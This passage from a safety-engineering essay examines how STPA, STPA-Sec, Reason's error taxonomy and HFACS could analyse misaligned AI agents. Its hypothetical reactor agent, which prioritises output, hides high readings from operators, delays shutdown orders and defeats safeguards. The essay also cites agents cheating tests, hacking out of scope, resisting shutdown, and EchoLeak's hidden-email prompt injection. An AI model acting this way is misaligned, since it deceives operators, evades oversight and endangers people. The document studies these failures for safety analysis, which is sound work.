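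The class of cause depends on which control loop the analyst examines. Leveson and Thomas describe a Navy pilot who fired a dummy missile at the aircraft in front in a planned test. The designers had programmed the software to substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy missile's way, so the software fired a live one. In the pilot's loop, the controlled process responded wrongly to the right command. The software is the controller in its own loop, where its algorithm was at fault.

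### One preference in all four classes

The reactor agent also belongs to two loops, since it controls the vent and the operators control it. Suppose the unsafe control action is that the operators do not shut the reactor down when the pressure is above the limit. If the agent puts output first, its preference could cause a problem in any of the four classes:

- **The controller.** The gauge shows the danger, but the operators wait because the agent advised them that the pressure would soon fall.
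- **The feedback.** The agent writes the shift report and leaves out the high pressure, because the operators would slow the feed if they knew.
- **The control path.** The operators order a shutdown, but the order joins a queue that the agent manages, behind the production jobs.
- **The controlled process.** The order arrives, and the agent keeps the reactor running.

None of these flaws requires a plan to deceive anybody. In the earlier example, an agent with a λ of 2 would not give up three tonnes of product to raise an alarm. A truthful shift report would lose the same three tonnes if it led the operators to slow the feed, so the agent has the same reason to leave the pressure out of the report.

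An analyst who took the classes in order might write four findings and recommend four repairs: training for the operators, a fixed format for the report, a separate line for shutdown orders, and an automatic cut-off. Each repair is sensible, but she could easily miss the findings' common cause. Under Thomas's procedure, she stops refining a scenario once she has a solution. The fixed format solves the feedback problem at the broad level, so she may never ask why the agent left the pressure out. Thomas's question about responsibilities might prompt her to ask, but it applies to the controller in the loop under study, and here that is the operators.

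Leveson and Thomas offer a partial safeguard against this. They say the most common mistake in this step is to list separate causal factors instead of writing a scenario that connects them, because a list hides how the factors interact. An analyst who avoided this mistake could write one scenario in which the agent's preference affects the advice, the report, the queue and the response to the order. But their warning concerns factors that combine to produce one unsafe control action, so it wouldn't lead her to compare that scenario with one about the inspection the agent skipped last month. To do that, she would have to collect every scenario in which the agent appears, in any role, and ask whether one objective would explain them all.

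She could also make the opposite mistake and attribute unrelated faults to a single objective. A report may lack a reading because of a formatting bug, and a queue may be slow because it is full. This is a real risk because there is evidence that language models' errors are often scattered. She can check whether the faults consistently favour production. If the report omits high and low readings alike, a bug is more likely. If it omits only the readings that would slow production, and the queue delays only the orders that would stop it, a common objective is the better explanation. A few incidents won't settle the question, because a bug can happen to favour production too.

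### What security analysts did about intent

Security analysts have used STPA against deliberate attacks for more than a decade. William Young, a US Air Force officer, and Leveson proposed a version called STPA-Sec. They argued that safety and security specialists do much the same job, except that safety specialists try to prevent losses that well-meaning people cause by accident, while security specialists try to prevent losses that hostile people cause on purpose. Investigators may never be able to establish what somebody intended.

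Young and Leveson still wanted analysts to consider intent, but only after working out which losses are unacceptable and which weaknesses in the system could lead to them. A list of weaknesses is likely to be far shorter than a list of possible attackers. Controlling the weaknesses also protects against attackers nobody thought of, including insiders.

One of their examples is Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. As they describe it, the control system's process model showed the centrifuges turning more slowly than they were, so the system ordered them to speed up when they were already at full speed. False feedback caused this flaw, as it did the one that destroyed the Mars Polar Lander, but here somebody produced the feedback deliberately.

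Leveson and Thomas build this approach into the *Handbook*. The control structure and the unsafe control actions stay the same, and the question about an adversary comes only in the last step, at four points:

- Could an adversary have introduced the flaw in the control algorithm?
- Could an adversary fake, alter, block or read the feedback?
- Could an adversary do any of these to the command?
- Could an adversary act on the controlled process?

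In the braking example, an adversary might fake a low wheel speed, or inject a command that switches the brakes to a mode in which the automatic brake has no effect. The four points closely match Thomas's four classes.

Schmittner, Ma and Puschner (2016), in *Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis*, later applied STPA-Sec to the battery management system of a hybrid car and found several limitations. They proposed improvements that they say identify high-level security scenarios better. These include guidewords for analysts, such as tampered feedback, injection of a manipulated control algorithm, and deliberate congestion of the feedback path.

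*Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* (Torkildson, Li and Johnsen, 2019) questions whether analysts should leave security until they look for causes, after they have finished analysing the safety risks. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* argues that STPA-Sec gives too little weight to problems such as leaked data, which may never cause an accident, and proposes following the data through the system instead. That criticism is partly about emphasis, since the *Handbook* includes the loss of sensitive information among its examples of losses. STPA-SafeSec, which Ivo Friedberg and colleagues published in 2017, analyses safety and security together and traces how weaknesses in the components could affect safety. They tried it on a case from the electricity grid.

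These extensions mostly help analysts find where an attacker could get in and what the attacker could do there. They help less with a controller that was part of the system from the start.

### Whether the adversary question fits a misaligned agent

An analyst at the reactor who asked whether an adversary had introduced the flaw in the agent's algorithm would correctly answer no, since the low λ came from the training simulator, and she might then move on. That question suits cases where somebody has tampered with the training data, but misalignment can arise without an adversary.

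The other three questions transfer better if she asks them about the operators' loop and replaces "an adversary" with "the agent". Could the agent affect what the operators learn about the reactor, what happens to their orders, or how the plant responds? Leveson and Thomas apply the feedback question to any information a controller receives, so it also covers the agent's advice to wait. All four problems in the operators' loop would then come up. But nobody has interfered with the agent's own loop, so there the analyst still has to ask what the agent pursues.

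How the analyst should use the answers depends on how the agent differs from a saboteur. The agent has a reason to interfere with a safeguard only when the safeguard would hinder its objective more than help it. It has no reason to touch a smoke alarm that never interrupts production. If the analyst treats the agent as an enemy of the plant, she may spend as much effort protecting the smoke alarm as protecting the shutdown line.

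Young and Leveson lose little by postponing the question of intent, because engineers can't change what attackers want. The developers of an AI system can at least try to change what it pursues. An analyst who records four separate flaws may repair each one and never consider retraining. Recording the one objective behind them would point her to retraining, which could fix all four at once, provided that the new training doesn't reward the same preference. She would still want the other repairs, because retraining might fail without anybody noticing.

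### The worst-case reply

A defender of STPA could reply that its analysts already assume safeguards may fail. Leveson and Thomas have them record an unsafe control action even when a safeguard exists. For example, analysts list a failure of the automatic brake even though the pilots may be able to brake by hand. They then derive a constraint by inverting the unsafe action, so the reactor agent must open the vent whenever the pressure is above the limit. That constraint is the same whether the agent would break it because of a blocked sensor, a wrong threshold or a preference for output.

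Carlucci and colleagues derive a constraint of this sort for AI developers. Safeguards and oversight must match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. If they fall short, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the model may do. The constraint does not refer to any objective, and it would also be appropriate for an aligned model.

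The defender is correct that intent doesn't change any constraint, but it does affect how engineers find out whether a constraint holds. To detect the mismatch, a developer has to measure the model's capabilities, usually by testing it, and the results depend on how the model behaves in the tests. The developer therefore has to consider whether the model has an interest in the results, which isn't a concern when an engineer measures the flow through a pump.

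A harder problem for the reply is that "worst case" is ambiguous. In the *Handbook* it means unlucky circumstances, such as a tailwind when the brakes malfunction and a crew that reacts too late. If analysts took it to mean that every safeguard fails at once, no plant would pass. They have to judge which safeguards can back each other up, which requires knowing what could make several fail together.

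STAMP's supporters know this problem from physical systems. Leveson and Thomas criticise older methods for assuming that components behave independently. One of their examples is an airliner whose battery maker had calculated that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. In one case, fans and valves should have carried the smoke away from the cabin, but the malfunction had also cut power to the valves.

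Engineers can find a shared power supply on a wiring diagram and separate the circuits. The agent's objective isn't on any diagram, and its effects can spread to a safeguard that engineers add later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plant has four safeguards and that each fails one time in ten for ordinary, unrelated reasons. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the agent's objective leads it to defeat every safeguard it can reach:

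| Design | Chance that all four fail, ignoring the agent | Chance that all four fail, including the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent can reach all four | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| Agent can reach all four, but each fails half as often | 1 in 160,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| Agent can reach only two | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 5,000 |

Making every safeguard twice as reliable hardly helps, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the agent. Moving two safeguards out of the agent's reach reduces the risk about fiftyfold. An analyst who ignored the agent would spend the money on reliability instead.

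Leveson and Thomas would distrust the figures, since they think people are very bad at estimating the likelihood of unusual events, and nobody can measure the 1%. But the ranking of the last two designs doesn't depend much on that number. Moving two safeguards out of reach is better as long as the true chance is above about one in 10,000.

The defender can accept all this and still keep the agent's objective out of the analysis by relying only on safeguards that work without the agent's cooperation, such as a relief valve or operators with their own gauge. Barrett and colleagues point out that an AI may act much faster than its human controllers, which limits how far people can take over. The plant may have bought the agent to make the decisions that people make too slowly, and for those decisions its engineers have to ask what objective the agent pursues.

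## Violations in Reason's taxonomy and HFACS

Accident investigators who study human behavior have long distinguished errors from violations, in which a person knowingly breaks a rule. STAMP has no heading for this distinction, which comes largely from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. Many investigators learn it through HFACS (Human Factors Analysis and Classification System), a scheme for coding accident causes that builds on Reason's work. *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) Applications in Transportation Human Factors* (Lv, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ranks HFACS among the most widely adopted frameworks of its kind. The reactor agent knows the pressure limit and doesn't enforce it, so "violation" seems a natural name for what it does.

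### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

In *Human Error* (1990), Reason sorts unsafe acts by what the person intended. Someone who doesn't do what they meant to do has made a slip or a lapse. A slip is a failure of attention, such as pressing the button next to the right one, and a lapse is a failure of memory, such as forgetting a step. Someone who carries out a bad plan as intended has made a mistake. Some mistakes come from applying a bad rule, or a good rule in the wrong situation. Others come from reasoning badly about a situation that no rule covers.

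Reason defines a violation as a deliberate, but not necessarily reprehensible, departure from the practices that keep a hazardous system safe. He calls habitual violations routine and isolated ones exceptional. His diagram of unsafe acts includes sabotage, since a saboteur also breaks rules on purpose. He leaves it aside because he mainly wants to explain people who break rules without meaning to damage the system.

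His *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) covers motives in more detail. People commit optimising violations for excitement or satisfaction, and necessary violations because they see no other way to get the job done, often because the organisation has given them the wrong tools. Reason also offers a series of questions for judging culpability. If the person intended both the act and its harmful consequences, the case is sabotage and the questions end there. If the person knowingly broke a procedure without intending harm, the investigator asks whether the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct.

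Any of Reason's basic types could explain why the reactor agent left the vent shut:

| Reason's category | What happens at the reactor | Heading in STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The agent decides to open the vent but sends the command to a different reactor | Inadequate control algorithm |
| Lapse | Operators warned the agent that the gauge reads low, but the warning has dropped out of the text it works from | Flawed process model |
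| Mistake with a rule | The agent applies a threshold that is too high | Inadequate control algorithm |
| Mistake in reasoning | The agent wrongly predicts that the pressure will soon fall | Flawed process model |
| Violation | The agent knows the limit applies and keeps the vent shut for the sake of output | Inadequate control algorithm, if the analyst writes out the objective |

Reason's terms add little for slips, lapses and mistakes, because STPA already leads the analyst to the faulty part. In the last row, the term "violation" adds that the agent knew the rule, which "inadequate control algorithm" leaves out.

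### How investigators code a violation

Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident getting through when the holes line up. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, complained that his theory never defined the holes. They drew up a list from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents and refined it with military and civilian data. The list has four levels, and each influences the one below it:

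- **Organisational influences** include budgets, policies and the pace of work.
- **Unsafe supervision** covers poor guidance, badly planned operations, known problems that nobody corrects, and supervisors who break rules themselves.
- **Preconditions for unsafe acts** include fatigue, illness, overconfidence and bad coordination among the crew.
- **Unsafe acts** are what the crew did, and they are either errors or violations.

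Shappell and Wiegmann define violations as "willful disregard" for the rules that govern safe flight. One of their examples of a routine violation is a motorist who always drives 64 mph in a 55 mph zone, where the police stop nobody going less than 10 mph over the limit. Because the authorities tolerate routine violations, investigators have to look up the chain of command for whoever isn't enforcing the rule. Similarly, if two inexperienced pilots crash in bad weather at night, Shappell and Wiegmann would have the investigator trace what looks like crew error back to the supervisor who paired them and sent them out.

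Driving once at 105 mph in the same zone is an exceptional violation because it is neither typical of the driver nor tolerated by the authorities. How extreme it is doesn't affect the classification. Shappell and Wiegmann consider exceptional violations particularly hard to predict, and report that people who survive them often can't explain what they did.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) version 8.0* (2022) uses the milder term "known deviations". Investigators must choose exactly one of three codes. A work-around means somebody disregarded a rule to do what she believed was best in the circumstances. Normalisation of deviance means she followed an unofficial practice that her unit accepted. Indiscipline means she knew the standard and ignored it "without cause or need". Each code applies only if she didn't intend the bad outcome.

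### Whether the agent broke a rule it knew

An act is a violation only if a rule exists, the actor knows it, and the actor chooses not to follow it. AI agents meet these conditions to different degrees.

An agent that games a metric may not have broken any rule. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, mention an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning showed a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping unit tests, which check whether code works. If its only instruction had been to make the tests pass, skipping them might satisfy the wording, and an investigator using HFACS would find no rule that the agent disregarded. The investigator couldn't easily call it an error either, because Shappell and Wiegmann define errors as activities that fail to achieve their intended outcome, and this plan would have achieved the agent's goal. If the developers add "do not skip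 tests" to the instructions, the same behaviour by the same agent becomes a violation.

Reason's definition is wider because it covers practices that people consider necessary for safety, whether or not they are written down. An investigator using it could ask whether the agent knew that its testers wanted working code. If the agent's reasoning described the plan as a cheat, that would be good evidence that it did. The investigator would still need to recommend more than a new rule about tests, because an agent that pursues the score can look for a shortcut that no rule mentions.

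The concept of a violation fits much better when an agent breaks an instruction in order to finish its task. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes investigators who said that OpenAI's agents "knew hacking Hugging Face was out of scope" when they attacked it in July 2026. Reason would call this a necessary violation if the agents saw no permitted way to succeed, and the military code for it would be a work-around.

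The label "necessary violation" leads an investigator to ask whether the agent could have finished the job within the rules. The same paper examined 22 incidents involving AI agents and found six in which the reports show that the agent couldn't. In nine others, the reports don't indicate whether a permitted route would have worked. An analyst using the *STPA Handbook* could ask the same question, but nothing in its list of algorithm flaws would prompt her to. The label therefore adds something to STAMP, if the test is whether existing terms already prompt analysts to look for the cause.

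In runs that the UK AI Security Institute reported, a badly configured prompt led an agent to believe, wrongly, that its task had no solution. If an agent knowingly breaks a rule because of such a belief, the act is a violation in Reason's sense, and it also results from what STAMP calls a flawed process model. Correcting the belief might be enough to stop the agent from breaking the rule, but it would also be wise to ask what the agent will do when a task really is impossible.

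Reason's questions about whether a procedure is intelligible and correct are useful here too. When Google DeepMind's researchers clarified that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the maths problems, Gemini stopped resisting. An investigator who began with Reason's questions would have suspected the instructions early and hesitated to call the resistance a violation.

The hardest agent to classify is one that pursues a goal nobody gave it. Leaving the vent closed meets all the conditions for a violation, since the reactor agent knows the limit, knows that the operators want it observed, and breaks it anyway. But the violation isn't exceptional, because the agent would do it again. It is habitual, like a routine violation, but the operators don't tolerate it. Nor is it a necessary violation, since nothing stops the agent from opening the vent.

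The military codes fit no better. A work-around is a violation that somebody believes is the best course of action. The agent may be doing what is best for output, but it is hard to say that it believes this is the best course when it knows what its operators want. No accepted practice at the plant explains the closed vent. Indiscipline means ignoring a standard without a reason, and the agent has a reason for ignoring the limit. An investigator who must choose one code would probably choose indiscipline, and a reader of her report would picture a reckless operator instead of an agent that consistently prefers output.

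One level above unsafe acts, HFACS includes a cause that resembles a wrong objective more closely. Shappell and Wiegmann list "misplaced motivation" among the adverse mental states that can precede an unsafe act, and say that attitudes such as arrogance make violations more likely. An investigator could therefore code the closed vent as a violation and misplaced motivation as its precondition. Misplaced motivation is nearer to a low λ than any of the flaws listed in the *Handbook*. However, it is only one item in a list that also includes distraction and tiredness, and HFACS doesn't require the investigator to record what the motivation was or which other decisions it might affect.

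An agent with its own goal may also break no rules. Barrett and colleagues describe a version of their chat-monitoring agent that appears to flag conversations as expected but chooses what to flag based on what best serves its own goals. An investigator would find nothing to code because the agent has not yet done anything wrong. STPA has an advantage here because analysts use it to look for contexts in which a controller could act unsafely before it does.

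The taxonomies do not cover an agent that wants to cause harm. Reason excluded sabotage, and the military codes exclude any outcome the person intended, so neither covers the co-pilot who deliberately crashed Germanwings flight 9525. Nor would they cover an agent that kept the vent shut to destroy the reactor. They do cover the reactor agent, because it accepts a rupture as a side effect without seeking one. The taxonomies are therefore most useful for cases between honest error and malice, and many of the misbehaving agents that researchers have described seem to belong there.

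### Habit, supervision and fatigue

Other HFACS categories fit AI agents only if an analyst changes what they mean. A motorist's speeding becomes a habit because he gets away with it, and training can have a similar effect. The reactor's simulator never lowered an agent's score just for ignoring the limit, so the developers in effect acted like police who let drivers speed. An HFACS investigator who looked up the chain for whoever failed to enforce the rule would find the developers, which is useful. But stricter policing slows the same drivers down, whereas operators' objections will not change an agent that doesn't learn on the job, so its developers have to retrain it.

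The term "exceptional violation" changes meaning more when applied to an AI agent. Investigators can't rerun a pilot's decision to fly under a bridge a thousand times to see how often he would do it, so they treat the flight as out of character. Engineers can often run an agent through the same situation repeatedly. Suppose it ignores a rule in one run out of 200, which is a low rate of violation. If the plant gives it 1,000 such decisions, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. Engineers who have measured the rate can therefore plan for a kind of violation that Shappell and Wiegmann could reasonably describe as hard to predict in people.

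The HFACS categories for supervision apply to AI agents almost unchanged. Operators who know that the agent gives output too high a priority and keep it running have failed to correct a known problem. A manager who assigns it an unsupervised night shift has planned an inappropriate operation. One difference from a tolerant supervisor in aviation is that the people responsible for the agent may work at different companies, one that trained the model and another that runs it.

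Fatigue hardly applies to AI agents, yet the U.S. Department of Defense tells investigators that every unsafe act will have at least one individual precondition, and many of the available preconditions concern a person's body or mood. If an agent's errors became more scattered as it worked, as Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors do, an investigator would do better to record how long the session had lasted and what text the agent was working from than to write "fatigue". Starting a new session might help the agent, as sleep helps a pilot, but the label would suggest a cause that doesn't exist.

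### What AI researchers have borrowed

Several recent frameworks for AI failures borrow from this tradition, but most include errors and leave out violations. Ezell and colleagues draw on HFACS and similar methods to explain incidents involving AI agents. They look for system factors, such as training data and reward functions; contextual factors, such as an unclear task or a malicious web page; and cognitive errors in what the agent observes, understands, decides or does. In their framework, an agent that tries to manipulate a customer into buying a product, instead of finding one that meets her needs, has made a cognitive error because it did not perform the intended task.

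By a cognitive error, Ezell and colleagues mean a flaw that an observer can see in the agent's outputs or behaviour, and they reasonably want to avoid implying a human-like mental state. But the heading can hide a difference that matters for prevention. They discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Copilot may have mistaken the attacker's commands for the user's, or it may have recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Both possibilities are classed as cognitive errors, though in Reason's terms the first is a mistake and the second is close to a violation. In the first case engineers should help Copilot tell the commands apart, and in the second they should change what it does once it has recognised an attack.

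Other researchers have made similar choices:

- *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) has a taxonomy of ten failure modes for agents that use language models, and lists failing to follow an instruction among the reasoning failures, alongside missing or wrong context.
- *A Hierarchical Error Framework for Reliable Automated Coding in Communication Research* (2025) adapts Reason's levels of error to AI systems that classify texts, and replaces them with layers for knowledge, reasoning and complexity.
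- *OntoPret* (2025) does keep violations, because its purpose is to help machines tell a person's accidental slip from a deliberate shortcut.

So the violation category has mostly been dropped when people interpret machines' behavior, though it is still used when machines interpret people's. Concern about attributing mental states to machines doesn't require dropping it. STAMP already uses "belief" as a technical term that applies to a thermostat, and "known deviation" could work the same way. An investigator could require that the rule was among the agent's instructions, that the agent can correctly state that the rule applies to the case, and that it acts against the rule anyway. Each of these is a matter of evidence, though the last two are hard to establish for the moment of the act. Ezell and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its decision.

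### Comparing and combining HFACS with STAMP

*Systems-based accident analysis methods* (Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter, 2012) compares STAMP, HFACS and AcciMap, which maps causes and their connections across levels from government down to the people on the spot. Separate analysts, each using one method, independently examined a gorge walk at Mangatepopo in New Zealand on which six students and their teacher drowned. Their results differed significantly, and the paper recommends a modified AcciMap with a list of failure types for each industry.

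The study covered one accident and used different analysts for each method, so some of the differences may come from the analysts. It still shows that the choice of method can change what an investigation reports. For an AI incident, an investigator using HFACS is more likely to record that the agent broke a rule, because HFACS has a code for that, while one using STAMP is more likely to record missing feedback.

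Its recommendation was hard to carry out. Goode and Salmon tested a list of failure types of this kind in *Developing a contributing factor classification scheme for Rasmussen's AcciMap* and concluded that it did not yet meet the requirements for reliability and validity. Validity was acceptable, at about 74% and 75% in two measurements, when analysts only had to choose the right level of the system. When they had to choose specific descriptions of what went wrong, it fell to about 68% and 71%, which the researchers did not consider consistently acceptable.

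Two research teams have combined HFACS with STAMP, and both demonstrated their methods on the mid-air collision over Überlingen in southern Germany in July 2002. An air traffic controller in Zurich told one crew to descend while their cockpit collision-avoidance system told them to climb, and they followed the controller. The other aircraft's system told its crew to descend. Calling either crew's action a violation would explain very little, because the official guidance on which instruction took priority was unclear.

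Harris and Li (2010), in *An Extension of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, used STAMP's categories of control flaw to describe how a problem at one level of HFACS leads to a problem at the next. Researchers had found statistical links between the levels, but HFACS didn't explain the mechanism. Harris and Li also objected that HFACS lets outside influences enter an organisation only at the top. This suited naval aviation, where one body trained the pilots and ran the airfields, but not civil aviation, where errors pass between airlines, airports and air traffic services. AI incidents, like those in civil aviation, often involve several organisations. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents, the evaluation and the damaged systems did not all belong to the same one.

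Harris and Li also divide constraints into hard (physical barriers), firm (rules that people can breach) and soft (norms and culture). A violation can only breach a firm or soft constraint. A relief valve that opens by itself is a hard constraint, so the reactor agent can't violate it in this sense, whereas an instruction in the agent's prompt is at best a firm constraint.

Lower, Magott and Skorupski (2018) took the opposite approach in *A System-Theoretic Accident Model and Process with Human Factors Analysis*, keeping STAMP's control structure and building the HFACS levels into its components. They illustrated this with one thread of the Überlingen accident. At the reactor, an analyst might similarly write "violation" and "misplaced motivation" beside the agent, and "failed to correct a known problem" beside the operators. The control structure would show how the operators could have learned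 of the agent's motivation, which the HFACS codes alone would not. One accident can show that the two methods can be combined, but not that combining them leads to better recommendations.

### Labels, counting and explanation

The combined methods respond to an old complaint that classifying errors is not enough. Stringfellow described the best existing methods for analysing human and organisational hazards as no more than elaborate ways of classifying events. "Errors must be more than classified and categorized," she wrote, because engineers have to prevent them in design. Dekker made a related objection to HFACS in 2001. As Harris and Li summarise it, he thought that its users confuse categorising with analysing, and that it moves human error higher up the organisation without solving anything.

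This is a strong objection to using a label as a finding. On its own, "violation" explains no more than "inadequate control algorithm" does, and it invites blame more readily.

Defenders of labels argue that they let people count and compare. Shappell and Wiegmann developed HFACS because most accident databases had no theory of error behind them, so nobody could aim prevention at specific causes or measure whether it worked. Harris and Li add that a detailed reconstruction of one accident, however good, can't be combined with others to reveal wider patterns. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019) reviewed 73 published applications of systems methods and found that 43 used HFACS and only six used STAMP's accident-analysis method. It also found that analysts identified more factors at the lower levels of the system than at the higher ones. That pattern would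 have been hard to see without common categories, but it also partly supports the critics, because these methods are supposed to draw attention to the higher levels.

Counting requires analysts to apply the labels consistently. In 2015, Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell reviewed 14 papers with data on HFACS, which Wiegmann and Shappell had created. They concluded that most reported acceptable reliability, especially where coders had more training. In 2010, Olsen and Shorrock had found poor agreement among people who used the Australian Defence Force's version. STAMP's supporters can't claim a clear advantage, because *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, by Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, found no meaningful difference between STAMP's method, AcciMap and the newer AcciNet in how consistently analysts repeated their own results. Their companion study, *Are accident analysis methods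 fit for purpose?*, called for more evidence before investigators use such methods with confidence.

Disagreement between coders distorts the counts most for rare categories, and violations are less common than errors. In a hypothetical set of 100 incidents, 10 are violations, 90 are errors, and a coder mislabels one in five of each. She correctly labels 8 of the violations but labels 18 of the errors as violations. Her database shows 26 violations, more than twice the true number, and about 70% of them are really errors. Developers who relied on it would put too much effort into changing their agents' objectives and too little into writing clearer instructions.

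Researchers have begun to use AI to assign the codes. *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis* (2025) trains a small language model to assign the military codes, including the one for known deviations, from accounts of general aviation accidents. Plioutsias and Sarkar (2026), in *Automating HFACS-Based Mishap Analysis Using AI-Assisted Text Classification*, also aim to automate this work, which people still do mostly by hand. A program may well be more consistent than a group of people, but it could be consistently wrong about which acts are errors and which are violations.

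For AI agents, the value of counting errors by category probably depends on what the categories describe. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reports on failures that went unnoticed in a working system of AI agents. The system's operators first sorted the failures by which job or file had failed, but abandoned this because it did not help them predict or prevent failures. Sorting by how each error had escaped notice worked better. For example, one piece of bad code that hid errors had been copied into many unrelated jobs, and a single scan for it protected them all. The evidence is limited, because the operators, a person and an AI collaborator, did the sorting themselves with no independent check. But it suggests that Stringfellow and Dekker are right about labels that only locate an error, as the four levels of HFACS largely do, and less right about labels that point to a defence. "Necessary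 violation" is a label of the second kind, since it directs developers to tasks that cannot be done within the rules.

The U.S. Department of Defense tries to keep labels from replacing analysis. Its investigators must find all the causes before they open the list of codes, then write a statement of the evidence for each code they choose. If they struggle to write the statement, the code probably doesn't apply.

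Public records of AI incidents rarely contain enough evidence to make that kind of statement about a violation. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) holds 487 records and separates the 380 in which an agent acted from those in which it was a target, a person acted on its output, or testers only elicited the behaviour. These records are enough to count what agents did, but counting violations also requires knowing what instructions each agent had and whether its reasoning mentioned them. Ezell and colleagues note that existing incident databases usually omit this information because it is sensitive, and recommend that developers keep it for investigators.
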